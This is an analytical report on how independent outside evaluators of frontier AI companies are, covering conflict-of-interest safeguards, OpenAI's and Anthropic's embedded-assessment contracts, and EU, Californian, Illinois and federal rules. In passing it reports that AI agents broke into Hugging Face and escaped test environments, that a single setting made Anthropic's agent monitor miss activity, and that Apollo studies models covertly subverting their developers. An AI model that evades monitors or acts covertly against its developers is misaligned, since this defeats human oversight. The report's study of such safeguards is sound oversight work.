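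Adan and colleagues point out that AEF-1 applies to one evaluation at a time and assumes that the evaluator already has access. An evaluator could satisfy it in March and lose access in April after an unwelcome report. The standard is also voluntary, and evaluators wrote it for themselves. They know the practical problems well, but they have an interest in rules that their own organisations can meet.

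Brundage and colleagues go further, proposing safeguards that become stricter as an audit claims to offer more certainty. At the lowest of their four levels, auditors only have to make standard disclosures about conflicts of interest. At the second, they must also have several sources of income, observe cooling-off periods and publish the terms of their engagement. From the third level up, someone other than the audited company must fund the audit. On this scale, an evaluation that Anthropic pays for could offer at most moderate assurance, however much access its evaluators have.

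Several people who helped write these recommendations work for evaluation organisations and would benefit if developers commissioned more audits. This conflict of interest is a reason for others to set the final rules, but it doesn't weaken the case for the third-level rule, because that rule would cost evaluators some of their easiest income.

Outsiders usually can't check whether evaluators meet such standards. Brundage and colleagues found that developers and evaluators almost always work under confidential contracts, and sometimes don't disclose even the evaluator's name. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms and a public register of evaluators' affiliations and financial interests. The register would be particularly useful for identifying evaluators' donors and parent companies, which a reader of a single report is unlikely to look up.

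### Before signing a contract

A developer and an evaluator can work through these steps together, and should finish before the evaluator receives access to the model.

1. Write down which decision the evaluation will inform and who else will rely on it.
2. Have someone outside the commercial unit, preferably a board committee, draw up a list of qualified evaluators and choose among them by lot. If only one is qualified, state this in the published report.
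3. List everything the evaluator has received from the developer in the past three years, including credits, and work out what share of its income this represents. Do the same for the developer's main rivals.
4. Find out who owns or funds the evaluator, and whether those people or companies hold shares in any AI developer.
5. List all other business between the developer and the evaluator's whole corporate group. If the group sells the developer's products, give the judgements that could stop a release to someone else.
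6. Ask both sides about any talks on a sale, an investment or a joint venture, and agree what will happen if such talks begin.
7. Collect declarations of shares, job applications and family ties from everyone who will work on the evaluation.
8. Fix the fee in advance, at a level that covers thorough work, and pay it in stages whatever the findings. Make any credits irrevocable until the evaluator has finished its follow-up tests.
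9. Decide who owns the test questions, keep some of them from the developer, and forbid training on the rest in writing.
10. Store the exact version of the model, and pay a second evaluator to repeat a random sample of the tests.
11. Let the evaluator reveal from the first day who chose it and who is paying. The right to publish its findings needs separate terms.
12. If a serious conflict remains, narrow the work or find another evaluator. If neither is possible, publish the conflict and don't describe the evaluation as independent.

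## Agreeing the terms for evaluators who work inside the company

Even an embedded evaluator who takes no money from a developer depends on it for her laptop, her login and permission to talk to its staff. The contract determines how much access she gets. Developers have few contracts to copy, because outside evaluators have worked inside leading AI companies only since March 2026.

### The first engagements

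That month, a METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking parts of the system that monitors the company's AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this the first embedded assessment of a leading developer. The researcher found that changing a single setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, so that Anthropic was much less likely to monitor it. METR described the flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so a tester with only a copy of the model would have had no reason to look for it.

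OpenAI hosted METR and Redwood Research for two projects in July and August. In one, a researcher from each nonprofit tested OpenAI's monitoring system over three weeks. In the other, three researchers investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI at first gave the three only two days on site and later invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

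That gave the investigators at most 18 working days between them. Charnock and colleagues point out that the investigators couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had far more material than they could read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". The investigators got some of what they asked for, including a fuller set of transcripts. But a team that has to ask for each extra day knows that the company can refuse, and may make only the requests least likely to annoy anyone.

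### OpenAI's four agreements

The November 2026 agreements are much larger. Apollo Research has six people for four months, or roughly 500 working days. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* presents all four agreements as pilots. Two of the assessors have published accounts of their own terms, in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

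| Term | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Models' inner workings during training |
| Duration | Four months | Unclear | Six weeks from early December | Unclear |
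| Access | Selected models, checkpoints, code, training data and monitoring records | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models with their chains of thought; selected tests and safety documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
| Payment | Unclear | METR takes no fees from developers | No fee; OpenAI covers computing and workspace | Unclear |
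| Publication | Two reports | Findings, after OpenAI's redactions | One report, on released models only | Some findings; the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
| Redaction | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because it is unfavourable | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information |
| Employee statements | Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof before publishing | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

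Unlike the others, Goodfire will help OpenAI debug training runs and improve its models' behaviour. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, compares this to contract work. The work may make the models safer, but an evaluator that helps fix a model shouldn't then judge it. OpenAI would therefore do better to call this arrangement technical assistance.

### Scope and access

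A developer limits the scope of an evaluation to stop outsiders from searching through all its secrets and to save the time of the engineers who have to answer their questions. A narrow scope can also make the result clearer. For example, Apollo will test four claims by OpenAI: that training did not encourage its models to subvert their developers' control, that strong tests don't bring such behaviour out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Readers of the reports will be able to see which claims held up.

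Apollo's access covers only agreed models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If Apollo examines three of OpenAI's models over two months and finds nothing, it can report only that it found no attempted subversion by those models in that period. Apollo should state that limit beside its conclusion, because journalists and customers rarely read a methods section.

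METR can set its own priorities and design its own searches, which is valuable, but OpenAI has limited this freedom to the one training run METR is examining. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the scope is "less expansive" than METR proposed in October. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to a broader METR study of its monitoring, but they have not yet agreed on what the study will cover.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded evaluators examine, at a minimum, how a developer monitors its agents, what permissions and security controls the agents have, and whether its models behave as intended. None of the four agreements focuses on permissions. thezvi identifies a more serious omission, that no assessor is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. An outsider with that task could find out whether a product head shortened a test or relaxed a pass mark,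 the decisions that commercial pressure is most likely to distort.

The access clause protects the developer's training methods and model weights (the numbers a developer computes in training, which a thief could use to run the model). But an evaluator who sees only selected evidence can't tell what is missing. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* cites an example from John Steidley of Palisade Research. If a model readily accepts being shut down in a test, an outsider needs internal records to tell whether the developer trained it to do well on that test.

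OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable, but that promise is hard to enforce, since an unfavourable document may also contain a trade secret. Charnock and colleagues would require the developer to grant any request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and to give the evaluator that reason. They also argue that people working on site can examine sensitive systems more safely than people connecting over the internet. A developer that refuses for security reasons should therefore have to explain why it wouldn't be safe enough for the evaluator to work in a locked room on a company laptop.

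Transluce can ask for more access as it works, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Every evaluator should ask for the right to publish this information, which would burden an honest developer very little. The contract should also set a deadline for answering requests. If OpenAI took a week to consider an important request, Transluce would lose a sixth of its time for the questions that depended on it.

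### Interviews and supervision

OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can interview, although Apollo can suggest names. NPR reported that the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who approaches them but isn't on the approved list. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. None of the four has access to the company's internal Slack, where staff message each other about their work, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale.

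The company has reasons for these limits. An engineer may know secrets about five projects when the evaluator has permission to examine only one, and engineers who spend all week in interviews can't do their own work. Charnock and colleagues add that employees may tell an evaluator more in casual conversation than through formal channels, including concerns they haven't raised with their managers. They list this among the developer's worries about confidentiality, but for the public it is one of the best reasons to have evaluators work inside the company.

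The approved list probably weakens findings more than any other term in Apollo's agreement. An employee who wants to report that her manager ignored a warning would have to do so with the company's knowledge, and OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees a month earlier in a dispute over sharing information. Even if everyone on the list is honest, the company can leave off the person who knows about the problem.

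Letting evaluators choose interviewees at random would reduce this risk. Suppose 100 engineers worked on a monitoring system and five of them know that it fails at night. An evaluator who draws 20 names at random has a 68 per cent chance of interviewing at least one of the five, whereas the chance may be zero if the company picks the 20. The company could still object to a name for a stated reason, such as the engineer's work on an unrelated secret project, and the evaluator would then draw another. Employees should also be able to approach the evaluators confidentially, provided that they discuss only the subject of the evaluation.

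Apollo also can't publish information based on its conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule protects OpenAI from having an engineer's mistake or offhand joke printed as fact. But suppose an engineer says that his team has been ignoring a monitor's alerts since June, and no log shows which alerts anyone read. Apollo couldn't prove this independently, so it could publish the claim only if OpenAI were willing to confirm an embarrassing fact about itself. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. A fairer rule would let evaluators report unconfirmed statements, labeled as unconfirmed and without names, and print the company's reply next to them.

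Supervision protects the developer from theft and accidental leaks. During the monitoring study last summer, the METR and Redwood researchers worked under escort, on OpenAI devices that "never left the premises", according to CNA. Other industries have similar rules. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank on site, the bank must give the inspectors workstations in a lockable room, and they receive read-only access to its systems. International nuclear inspectors may have to let officials from the country they are inspecting accompany them.

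An escort does little harm while an evaluator is reading code, but employees will speak less freely in an interview if a manager's assistant is sitting beside them. If the company logs every search the evaluator makes, the team responsible for a weakness can learn that she is pursuing it and prepare an explanation or quietly fix the fault before she documents it. The company should therefore keep escorts out of interviews, let only its security staff read the logs, and forbid them to share the logs with the team under examination.

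### Choosing the people, and limiting where they go next

OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who joins the pilot, and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Countries have a similar right over nuclear inspectors, partly to protect industrial secrets. A company could use the screen to reject its harshest critics, so it should have to name one of the three grounds in writing whenever it rejects someone, and the evaluator should publish how many people the company rejected.

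OpenAI includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods in its protocols for the assessors. Disclosure protects the company against evaluators with a stake in a rival. It also helps readers if it covers the right interests and the company shares the answers with them. Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, the evaluators' voluntary standard. Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises the standard's conflict rules in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. He argues that the employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, that the rules are too lenient about evaluators' families and friends, and that they let donors keep their stakes in AI companies undisclosed.

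Bak-Coleman illustrates this with a hypothetical evaluator who co-founded an AI company with his sister, gave her his shares and left to start an evaluation organisation. While he is evaluating the company, she offers him a job at four times his salary. A real evaluator is unlikely to have so many conflicts, and Bak-Coleman openly opposes the standard. But the job offer alone would be enough to distort an evaluation, and a contract can easily cover it by requiring both sides to report any job talks immediately. The letter that more than 100 AI researchers published in September set a condition that embedded evaluators have no other significant business with leading AI companies. That condition wouldn't cover this case, because the offer is to the evaluator personally and not to his organisation.

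Two of OpenAI's assessors have interests that readers should know about. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information cited by thezvi, and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire's owners value their independence, but another offer could come during the pilot. Apollo Research has worked with OpenAI to test training methods meant to stop models from scheming, and it will now examine what training encourages models to do. It also offers its own monitoring tool, Watcher, so it might gain a little from finding a developer's monitoring poor. Neither interest is a reason to exclude Apollo, but someone who had no part in the earlier research should review any conclusion that relies on it.

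A cooling-off period can stop an evaluator from taking a developer's secrets to a competitor, and it can also stop her from going to work for the developer. The developer has a strong reason to insist on the first restriction but gains nothing from the second. The public needs the second restriction as assurance that she isn't hoping for a job with the developer. American law imposes restrictions of the second kind in banking and auditing. Certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised, and senior auditors must wait a year before taking a senior financial post at a client.

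An evaluation organisation should therefore insist that the ban on joining the developer last at least as long as the ban on joining the developer's rivals. It can also resist very long restrictions on its staff. Charnock and colleagues observe that an evaluator bound by a cooling-off period may pose less risk to a company's secrets than the company's own employees, who may be free to leave for a competitor the next day.

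### The dispute over editorial control

For the monitoring study, OpenAI received a 61-page report. METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary and gave OpenAI the right to redact sensitive information from it. CNA reported that, unlike in some of their earlier evaluations, they could not independently disclose these redactions. Readers of the summary therefore can't tell whether OpenAI removed a password, an example or the most important qualification. The two groups said they expected more transparency in future.

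The November agreements are better in this respect. Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, a practice it calls "meta-transparency", and can say how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Transluce can say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. A developer is likely to redact less if it knows its redactions will attract attention.

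Transluce says it has editorial control over its report. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects that an investigation isn't truly independent if the company has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. Both are partly right, because Transluce decides what conclusions to draw, but OpenAI decides what Transluce can see and can ask it to remove some of the evidence. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to redact "evidence behind our conclusions". If a report says a safeguard failed but the demonstration is redacted, readers have to take the evaluator's word for it, and the company can suggest that the evaluator has exaggerated.

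Developers need some power to redact, because a report could reveal an unpatched weakness to criminals or a new training method to competitors. Charnock and colleagues would give the developer a narrowly defined right to remove sensitive information, while the evaluator keeps editorial control and indicates whether any cut affects the conclusions. The two sides could still disagree about what counts as sensitive. They could ask someone they both trust, perhaps an expert from another evaluation organisation, to read the full and public versions and state in a sentence or two whether the public one fairly represents the full one.

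Transluce has also agreed not to publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. OpenAI has an interest in keeping unreleased products secret, but one of the main reasons for putting evaluators inside a company is to find out what it does with models before release. If Transluce discovered that an internal model regularly deceived its users and that OpenAI's tests had missed this, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee, which will receive the complete report, but it could not tell the public. A better clause would let the evaluator describe the danger without naming the model or revealing what it can do. If OpenAI later released the model, the evaluator could publish the full result on the same day.

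The company may also ask for time to repair a fault before anyone publishes it. OpenAI has a protocol for such disclosure periods. The period should end on a fixed date, with an extension only if the evaluator agrees that the fault is still dangerous. Otherwise a company could avoid bad publicity by working slowly. The evaluator also needs the right to return and test the repair. After last summer's study, OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but neither group had verified this when they published.

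Developers also worry that a court could order them to hand over an evaluator's notes, as a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Charnock and colleagues reasonably suggest that evaluators promise to notify the developer of any such demand, where the law allows, and to seek confidential treatment for sensitive material. But a developer should not ask evaluators to keep no notes, because nobody could then check how they reached their conclusions.

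### Appeals, and ending the engagement early

If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce first raises the matter with its contact at the company. It can then go to executives and the Safety and Security Committee and, if that isn't enough, take concerns directly to the committee. The early steps spare OpenAI's executives from settling minor disputes, such as those over passwords. They can also cause delays that Transluce has no time for, so each step needs a limit of a day or two.

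The committee is a good choice to hear appeals because it can halt a release, but it has no known dedicated staff, which is a bigger problem for appeals than for most of its work. If three evaluators appeal in the same month, its part-time directors may have to rule on technical disputes using explanations that management has prepared. The committee should hear each evaluator in person, and OpenAI's executives should be absent for at least part of the meeting.

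Charnock and colleagues recommend making one senior employee formally accountable for responding to an evaluator's findings. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body. They also recommend that the developer publish which recommendations it accepts and report on its progress. Eventually, they want evaluators to take particularly serious concerns to a government body when everything else has failed. A contract can prepare for this now by stating that no confidentiality clause prevents an evaluator from telling the authorities about an immediate danger.

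Every developer will want the power to remove an evaluator who leaks secrets and to cut off her access within minutes, but it could use the same power against an evaluator who is close to an unwelcome finding. Charnock and colleagues mention exit clauses, which would let a developer withdraw before an evaluation's findings are published, as one way to persuade nervous companies to take part. Such a clause would do more damage than all the others together, because a company could read the draft, withdraw if it disliked it, and publish only good results. If six companies each ran an evaluation and three withdrew, the public would see three favourable reports and might conclude that the industry was in good order.

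A safer clause would let the developer end the work early only for a stated reason, such as a breach of security. If one person caused the breach, their organisation could send a replacement. The evaluator would keep the right to publish what it had already found, under the usual redaction rules, and to say who ended the work and when. The complete evidence would go to the board committee within a week.

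Often the company doesn't need to end an engagement, because it can decline to offer another. OpenAI and Transluce intend to start a longer assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access, but have not finalised the details. The six-week pilot ends in mid-January, so Transluce will probably be writing its first report while it negotiates the terms of the longer assessment, and its staff will know that a harsh report could lose them the broader access. METR is in a similar position with its unsettled monitoring study. Bak-Coleman lists future access among the pressures that AEF-1 cannot address. A contract can address it better than a standard can, by fixing the dates and minimum access of the next engagement before the first one starts.

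### How far the pilots fall short of the pledges

In September, Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Neither promise is precise, because a receptionist and a chief scientist are both employees but need different access. Charnock and colleagues compare evaluators with staff who carry out similar risk assessments, or with senior researchers on model behaviour. Mother Jones reports that METR proposed a similar standard in October, under which evaluators would have similar access to code and infrastructure to an employee studying the same questions.

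By this standard, OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Its assessors are on temporary pilots and can't read Slack, and OpenAI must approve the people Apollo and Transluce talk to. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Tomek Korbak, one of the dismissed staff, was OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators in the summer. In a post on X that NPR quoted, he wrote that embedded auditors need real employee-level access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". Mikita Balesni, another of the three, recalled watching outside auditors bargain with OpenAI for small improvements in access, and asking colleagues why this was still happening after Altman's promise. Both men have a grievance against the company, but the assessors' published terms support them on this point.

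OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, says the company is giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. The first argument justifies starting small, but it doesn't explain the approved list of interviewees or the ban on publishing results about internal models, since OpenAI could have tested looser terms with one assessor for a fortnight. It is also unclear which promise the company is trying to keep. According to ITPro, OpenAI says the programme supports its commitments under the White House accord, which fall short of what Altman asked for.

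The evaluators have defensible reasons to accept. Transluce will see material that outsiders have generally not had access to, and calls the pilot a first step. Apollo calls its own agreement an ambitious first step towards broader rights. Charnock and colleagues also want developers to begin now and improve later. If the evaluators had refused, OpenAI might have turned to less demanding ones, or to none. The drawback of a limited pilot is that a company can advertise that independent experts work in its offices, while few people read about what those experts can't see. An evaluator should accept only if it can publish the limits on its work from the first day, and should decide in advance which terms must improve before it will return.

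Anthropic seems closer to meeting its pledge, since METR's team there has begun to receive access similar to an employee's. That access doesn't show that every clause is sound, so the terms deserve the same scrutiny as OpenAI's, including those on who can end the arrangement and what METR can publish when Anthropic objects.

### When evaluators stay for years

Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment because developers constantly change their models and internal systems, and evaluators who stay can check whether a fix works. They propose that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every quarter. A permanent team is also not under pressure to win the next six-week contract, but evaluators who stay for years develop a different conflict of interest.

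An evaluator who eats lunch with the engineers every day will come to like some of them, and may hesitate to write a report that could keep one of them from being promoted. She also learns to see the company as its staff do, so an alert that worried her in her first week may look routine after she has seen it 40 times without consequences, much as NASA's managers got used to foam breaking off the space shuttle's fuel tank. The longer she stays, the more of her own advice she has to test. If she recommended a change to the monitoring system in January, by June she is testing something she helped design, and a failure would embarrass her as well as the company.

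The experiments on advisers give little support for this concern, because meeting the client did not significantly change the advisers' bias. But one meeting in an experiment is weak evidence about the effect of a year in the same office. Nobody has yet spent that long as an embedded evaluator at an AI company, so companies and evaluators have to address the risk in their contracts before anyone has measured it.

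Rotating evaluators is the most direct remedy, but knowledge is lost when they leave. METR found the flaw at Anthropic because its researcher had learned how the company's systems worked, and a newcomer would have to learn this again. Staggering the rotation reduces the loss. If a team of six replaces two members every four months, nobody stays longer than a year, and four people always have at least four months' experience. Few organisations have enough qualified staff to keep this up, so two evaluation organisations working at different developers might rotate less often and send each other reviewers between rotations.

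Review by colleagues who work outside the company is a cheaper safeguard. A reviewer who has never met the engineers reads the draft and the evidence, and asks why the team dropped a line of inquiry or softened a sentence. She should see the draft before the company does, so that she can tell the team's own judgements from changes the company requested. This can conflict with confidentiality rules. METR's strict separation of its Anthropic team from its other work protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also keeps out the colleagues best placed to notice that the team has grown too close to the company. The contract could name two outside reviewers who accept the same confidentiality and cooling-off terms as the team, read the evidence in the secure room for a few days each quarter, and otherwise stay away.

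## What laws and official rules require

A developer and an evaluator can agree on very weak independence terms unless a law or an official code sets a minimum. By late 2026, the European Union and several US states had begun to set such minimums. The EU's rules already apply, while the most detailed US state rules start between 2027 and 2029.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk", which in practice means the most advanced models on the European market. Companies can show compliance by signing the Code of Practice and following its safety and security chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The chapter's lead drafters assumed the duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, must comply another way. The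 European Commission enforces the Act through its AI Office and has been able to fine these companies since August 2026.

Under Appendix 3.5 of the chapter, signatories must have independent external evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to testing it themselves. An evaluator is independent if it has "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer, its subsidiaries or its associates. It must also reach its conclusions free from the developer's control. Contract terms and conflict-of-interest policies should help to ensure this freedom.

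The developer must give evaluators adequate access and time, and the chapter treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks. SecureBio had only four days with Astra, though other evaluators may have had longer. The developer also can't store or analyse evaluators' prompts or the model's answers without the evaluators' express permission. Otherwise it could see which danger they were investigating.

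The definition's weak point is the word "dependence". An evaluator that earns 60 per cent of its income from one developer clearly depends on it, and one that earns 2 per cent probably doesn't, but the Code doesn't say where between the two dependence begins. On a strict reading, even METR's free use of developers' models could count as operational dependence. The Code also leaves the treatment of an individual evaluator's shares, family ties and job applications to "suitable" conflict policies.

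In June 2026, the AI Office invited experts to an online workshop, planned for 15 July, on how independent and well qualified external evaluators should be, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026). The workshop did not cover experts whom the Commission itself appoints, so the EU could end up with different standards for them and for evaluators that developers hire.

### Two ways to go without an outsider

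A signatory doesn't need external evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code was published or have gone through the full risk assessment. The signatory must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm, or know of any other difference that would materially increase the risk. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on quick tests of general and dangerous capabilities, except for minor increases that add no material risk.

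The Code's exemption from external evaluation is reasonable for a cheaper or smaller version of a model that outsiders have already tested. But the developer compares the two models itself, and the Code is not entirely clear on whether a model that skipped external evaluation can become the reference for the next one. If it can, and a developer treats a two-point increase on a test as minor, its fifth release could score ten points above the last externally tested model. If a reference model turns out to be unsafe, the developer has six months to find another or complete the assessments it skipped.

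The other exception applies when the developer searches early and still fails to appoint a qualified evaluator. The Code's example of an adequate search is a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Some such exception is unavoidable because there are so few qualified evaluators. But a developer could also fail to find an evaluator because it offered a low fee or demanded the right to cut material from the report. The AI Office could guard against this by asking what terms the developer offered and why evaluators declined.

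### Experts whom the Commission appoints

The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It adopted detailed rules for these evaluations on 20 July 2026 in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*. The rules entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

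The developer has much less influence here than under the Code. The Commission picks the experts through a public call, a standing list, its scientific panel or a procurement procedure. A developer can submit a reasoned objection but can't choose the replacement. The Commission can demand as much access as the developer's own employees have, or more, and can require the developer to switch off logging that would reveal what the experts are testing. The assessors in OpenAI's pilots have no comparable rights.

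When it assesses an expert's independence, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer. It must also consider contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months, and the expert's earlier appointments by the Commission. Each expert must declare their interests and remain independent throughout the appointment. If a change puts the expert's independence in serious doubt, the Commission may end the appointment.

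None of these ties automatically disqualifies an expert. An engineer whose contract with a developer ended three months ago could still evaluate its model if the Commission judged that the rest of her record outweighed that tie. The Commission's scientific panel, which advises the AI Office, has stricter rules on current ties. Its members can't work for a developer as employees or contractors during their term, and their declarations of interest are public, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*.

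In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Uuk (2026) argued that the draft of these rules was weaker than the rules of comparable EU agencies. The European Medicines Agency restricts experts who have worked for the drug industry in the past three years, and the European Food Safety Authority makes its experts declare five years of interests. Uuk also objected that the draft's focus on contracts would miss research funding, free computing and seats on advisory boards.

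His proposals are more lenient at first than this criticism suggests. Until 2 August 2028, people could move straight from a developer into evaluation if they had no current ties, because there are so few experts. After that date, experts would be excluded if they had a relationship with any developer in the past 12 months that created a conflict. The Commission would weigh ties from 12 to 36 months back only if they were to the developer under evaluation. Both before and after that date, experts couldn't take a job with a developer for 12 months after their appointment.

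The Commission adopted part of this. The final regulation requires the declaration of interest that Uuk found missing from the draft, but it keeps the 12-month test and doesn't restrict the experts' next jobs. The lack of a restriction on next jobs is the most serious gap, because an expert can declare every past contract and still hope that the developer will hire her next month. The Commission would also lose fewer applicants with a ban on such jobs than with a long look-back, since the ban would exclude nobody for past work.

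### Illinois requires audits, and California defines auditors

Starting in 2028, Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers of the most advanced models to hire a third party every year for "an independent audit of compliance", as Charnock and colleagues quote it. The auditor checks whether the developer has met its duties under the law, which include publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks, rather than whether a particular model is dangerous. The clause does not list the ties that would disqualify an auditor.

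California, by contrast, enacted two laws about AI auditors on 9 September 2026, neither of which requires a developer to hire one. The more specific is AB 1405, whose text and earlier drafts appear in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From 1 January 2029, nobody may carry out a "covered" audit without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. An audit is covered if it assesses the internal controls that a developer needs to comply with state law. California already requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so an audit of whether they do would probably be covered, but a separate test of whether a model can help with virus design might not be.

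A registered auditor can't take on an audit if it has a financial, business, employment or other tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable audit fee doesn't count. The auditor also can't evaluate a system it materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the developer. People can't look for a job with the developer while they are working on its audit. A former employee of the developer who had a material role in the subject of the audit has to wait 12 months before auditing it.

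The legislature weakened the bill's rules on auditors' career moves before passing it. An earlier draft barred auditors from working for the developer for 12 months after the audit. The final law allows an auditor to apply for a job with the developer within days of signing a favourable report.

Where appropriate, the auditor's report must describe measures that would fix each deficiency. This is useful to the developer, but a year later the same audit firm may have to judge whether its own suggestion worked. The self-review rule would apply if the firm had materially designed the fix, but it isn't clear how detailed a suggestion must be to count as material design.

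Licensed accountants can follow their profession's own independence rules instead, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. For other auditors, the agency can investigate a breach, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. It must first give the auditor notice and a chance to correct the breach or contest the removal.

California's other law, SB 813, creates an official designation for "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes it as a voluntary framework that takes effect on 1 January. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria and procedures for suspending an organisation. The statute (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) requires the agency to consider whether an applicant manages its conflicts of interest and has no "operational or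 management dependence" on the company it assesses. This wording is close to the EU Code's but omits "financial". A verifier can accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

Both laws let a developer choose and pay its own verifier. The ban on result-based fees is sensible, but verifiers will still want to be hired again. SB 813 does require designated organisations to report each year on changes in their funding that affect their independence. The agency must also consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. These engineers will know what can be measured, but they will also be helping to write the rules for the people who judge their employers.

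SB 813 may also give developers a reason to look for a lenient verifier, because if someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, the fact that it passed an audit under a recognised standard is relevant evidence, though not conclusive. The version history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an early draft would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. The legislature dropped that presumption. The Institute for Law and AI states that SB 813 failed, which is true of this liability shield but not of the bill as a whole.

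Connecticut has passed a similar pilot scheme, according to the Institute. The state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five verification organisations. Their certificates would help a company in court but would not fully protect it.

### New York, Congress and the White House

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026). It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties. It doesn't require an independent audit, so New Yorkers may learn more about whether a developer follows its framework from the audit in Illinois.

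The federal FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would go further than any of the state laws. It would require the largest developers to hire licensed verification organisations, which would audit the developers' risk management and report to federal overseers. The Institute for Law and AI objects that developers would typically still select and pay their own auditors.

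Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, support the bill. They point out that the public learned of the summer's escapes from test environments only because the companies chose to disclose them, and that public companies don't decide whether their own accounts deserve a clean audit. Both have an interest in the idea, since Hadfield helped develop it and Freedman runs Fathom, the nonprofit that turned a version of it into model legislation. Their argument for compulsory checks is strong, but the comparison with accounting doesn't answer the Institute's objection, because public companies do choose and pay their auditors.

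The White House accord of 29 September 2026 covers only its six signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They agreed to maintain internal controls, work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, and make a board committee responsible for the subject. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), but it is voluntary and unenforceable in court. A signatory could therefore define "independent" however it liked. The accord may still be useful, because a company that has publicly promised an outside auditor will find it awkward not to have one.

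| Instrument | Who must use an outside evaluator | Test of independence | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with the most advanced models, with two exceptions | No dependence on the developer, and freedom from its control | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 |
| EU implementing regulation | Nobody; the Commission may appoint experts | Factors for the Commission to weigh, including contracts in the past 12 months | 10 August 2026 |
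| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers, every year | The audit clause lists no barred ties | 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody | A general test and several specific bans | 2029 |
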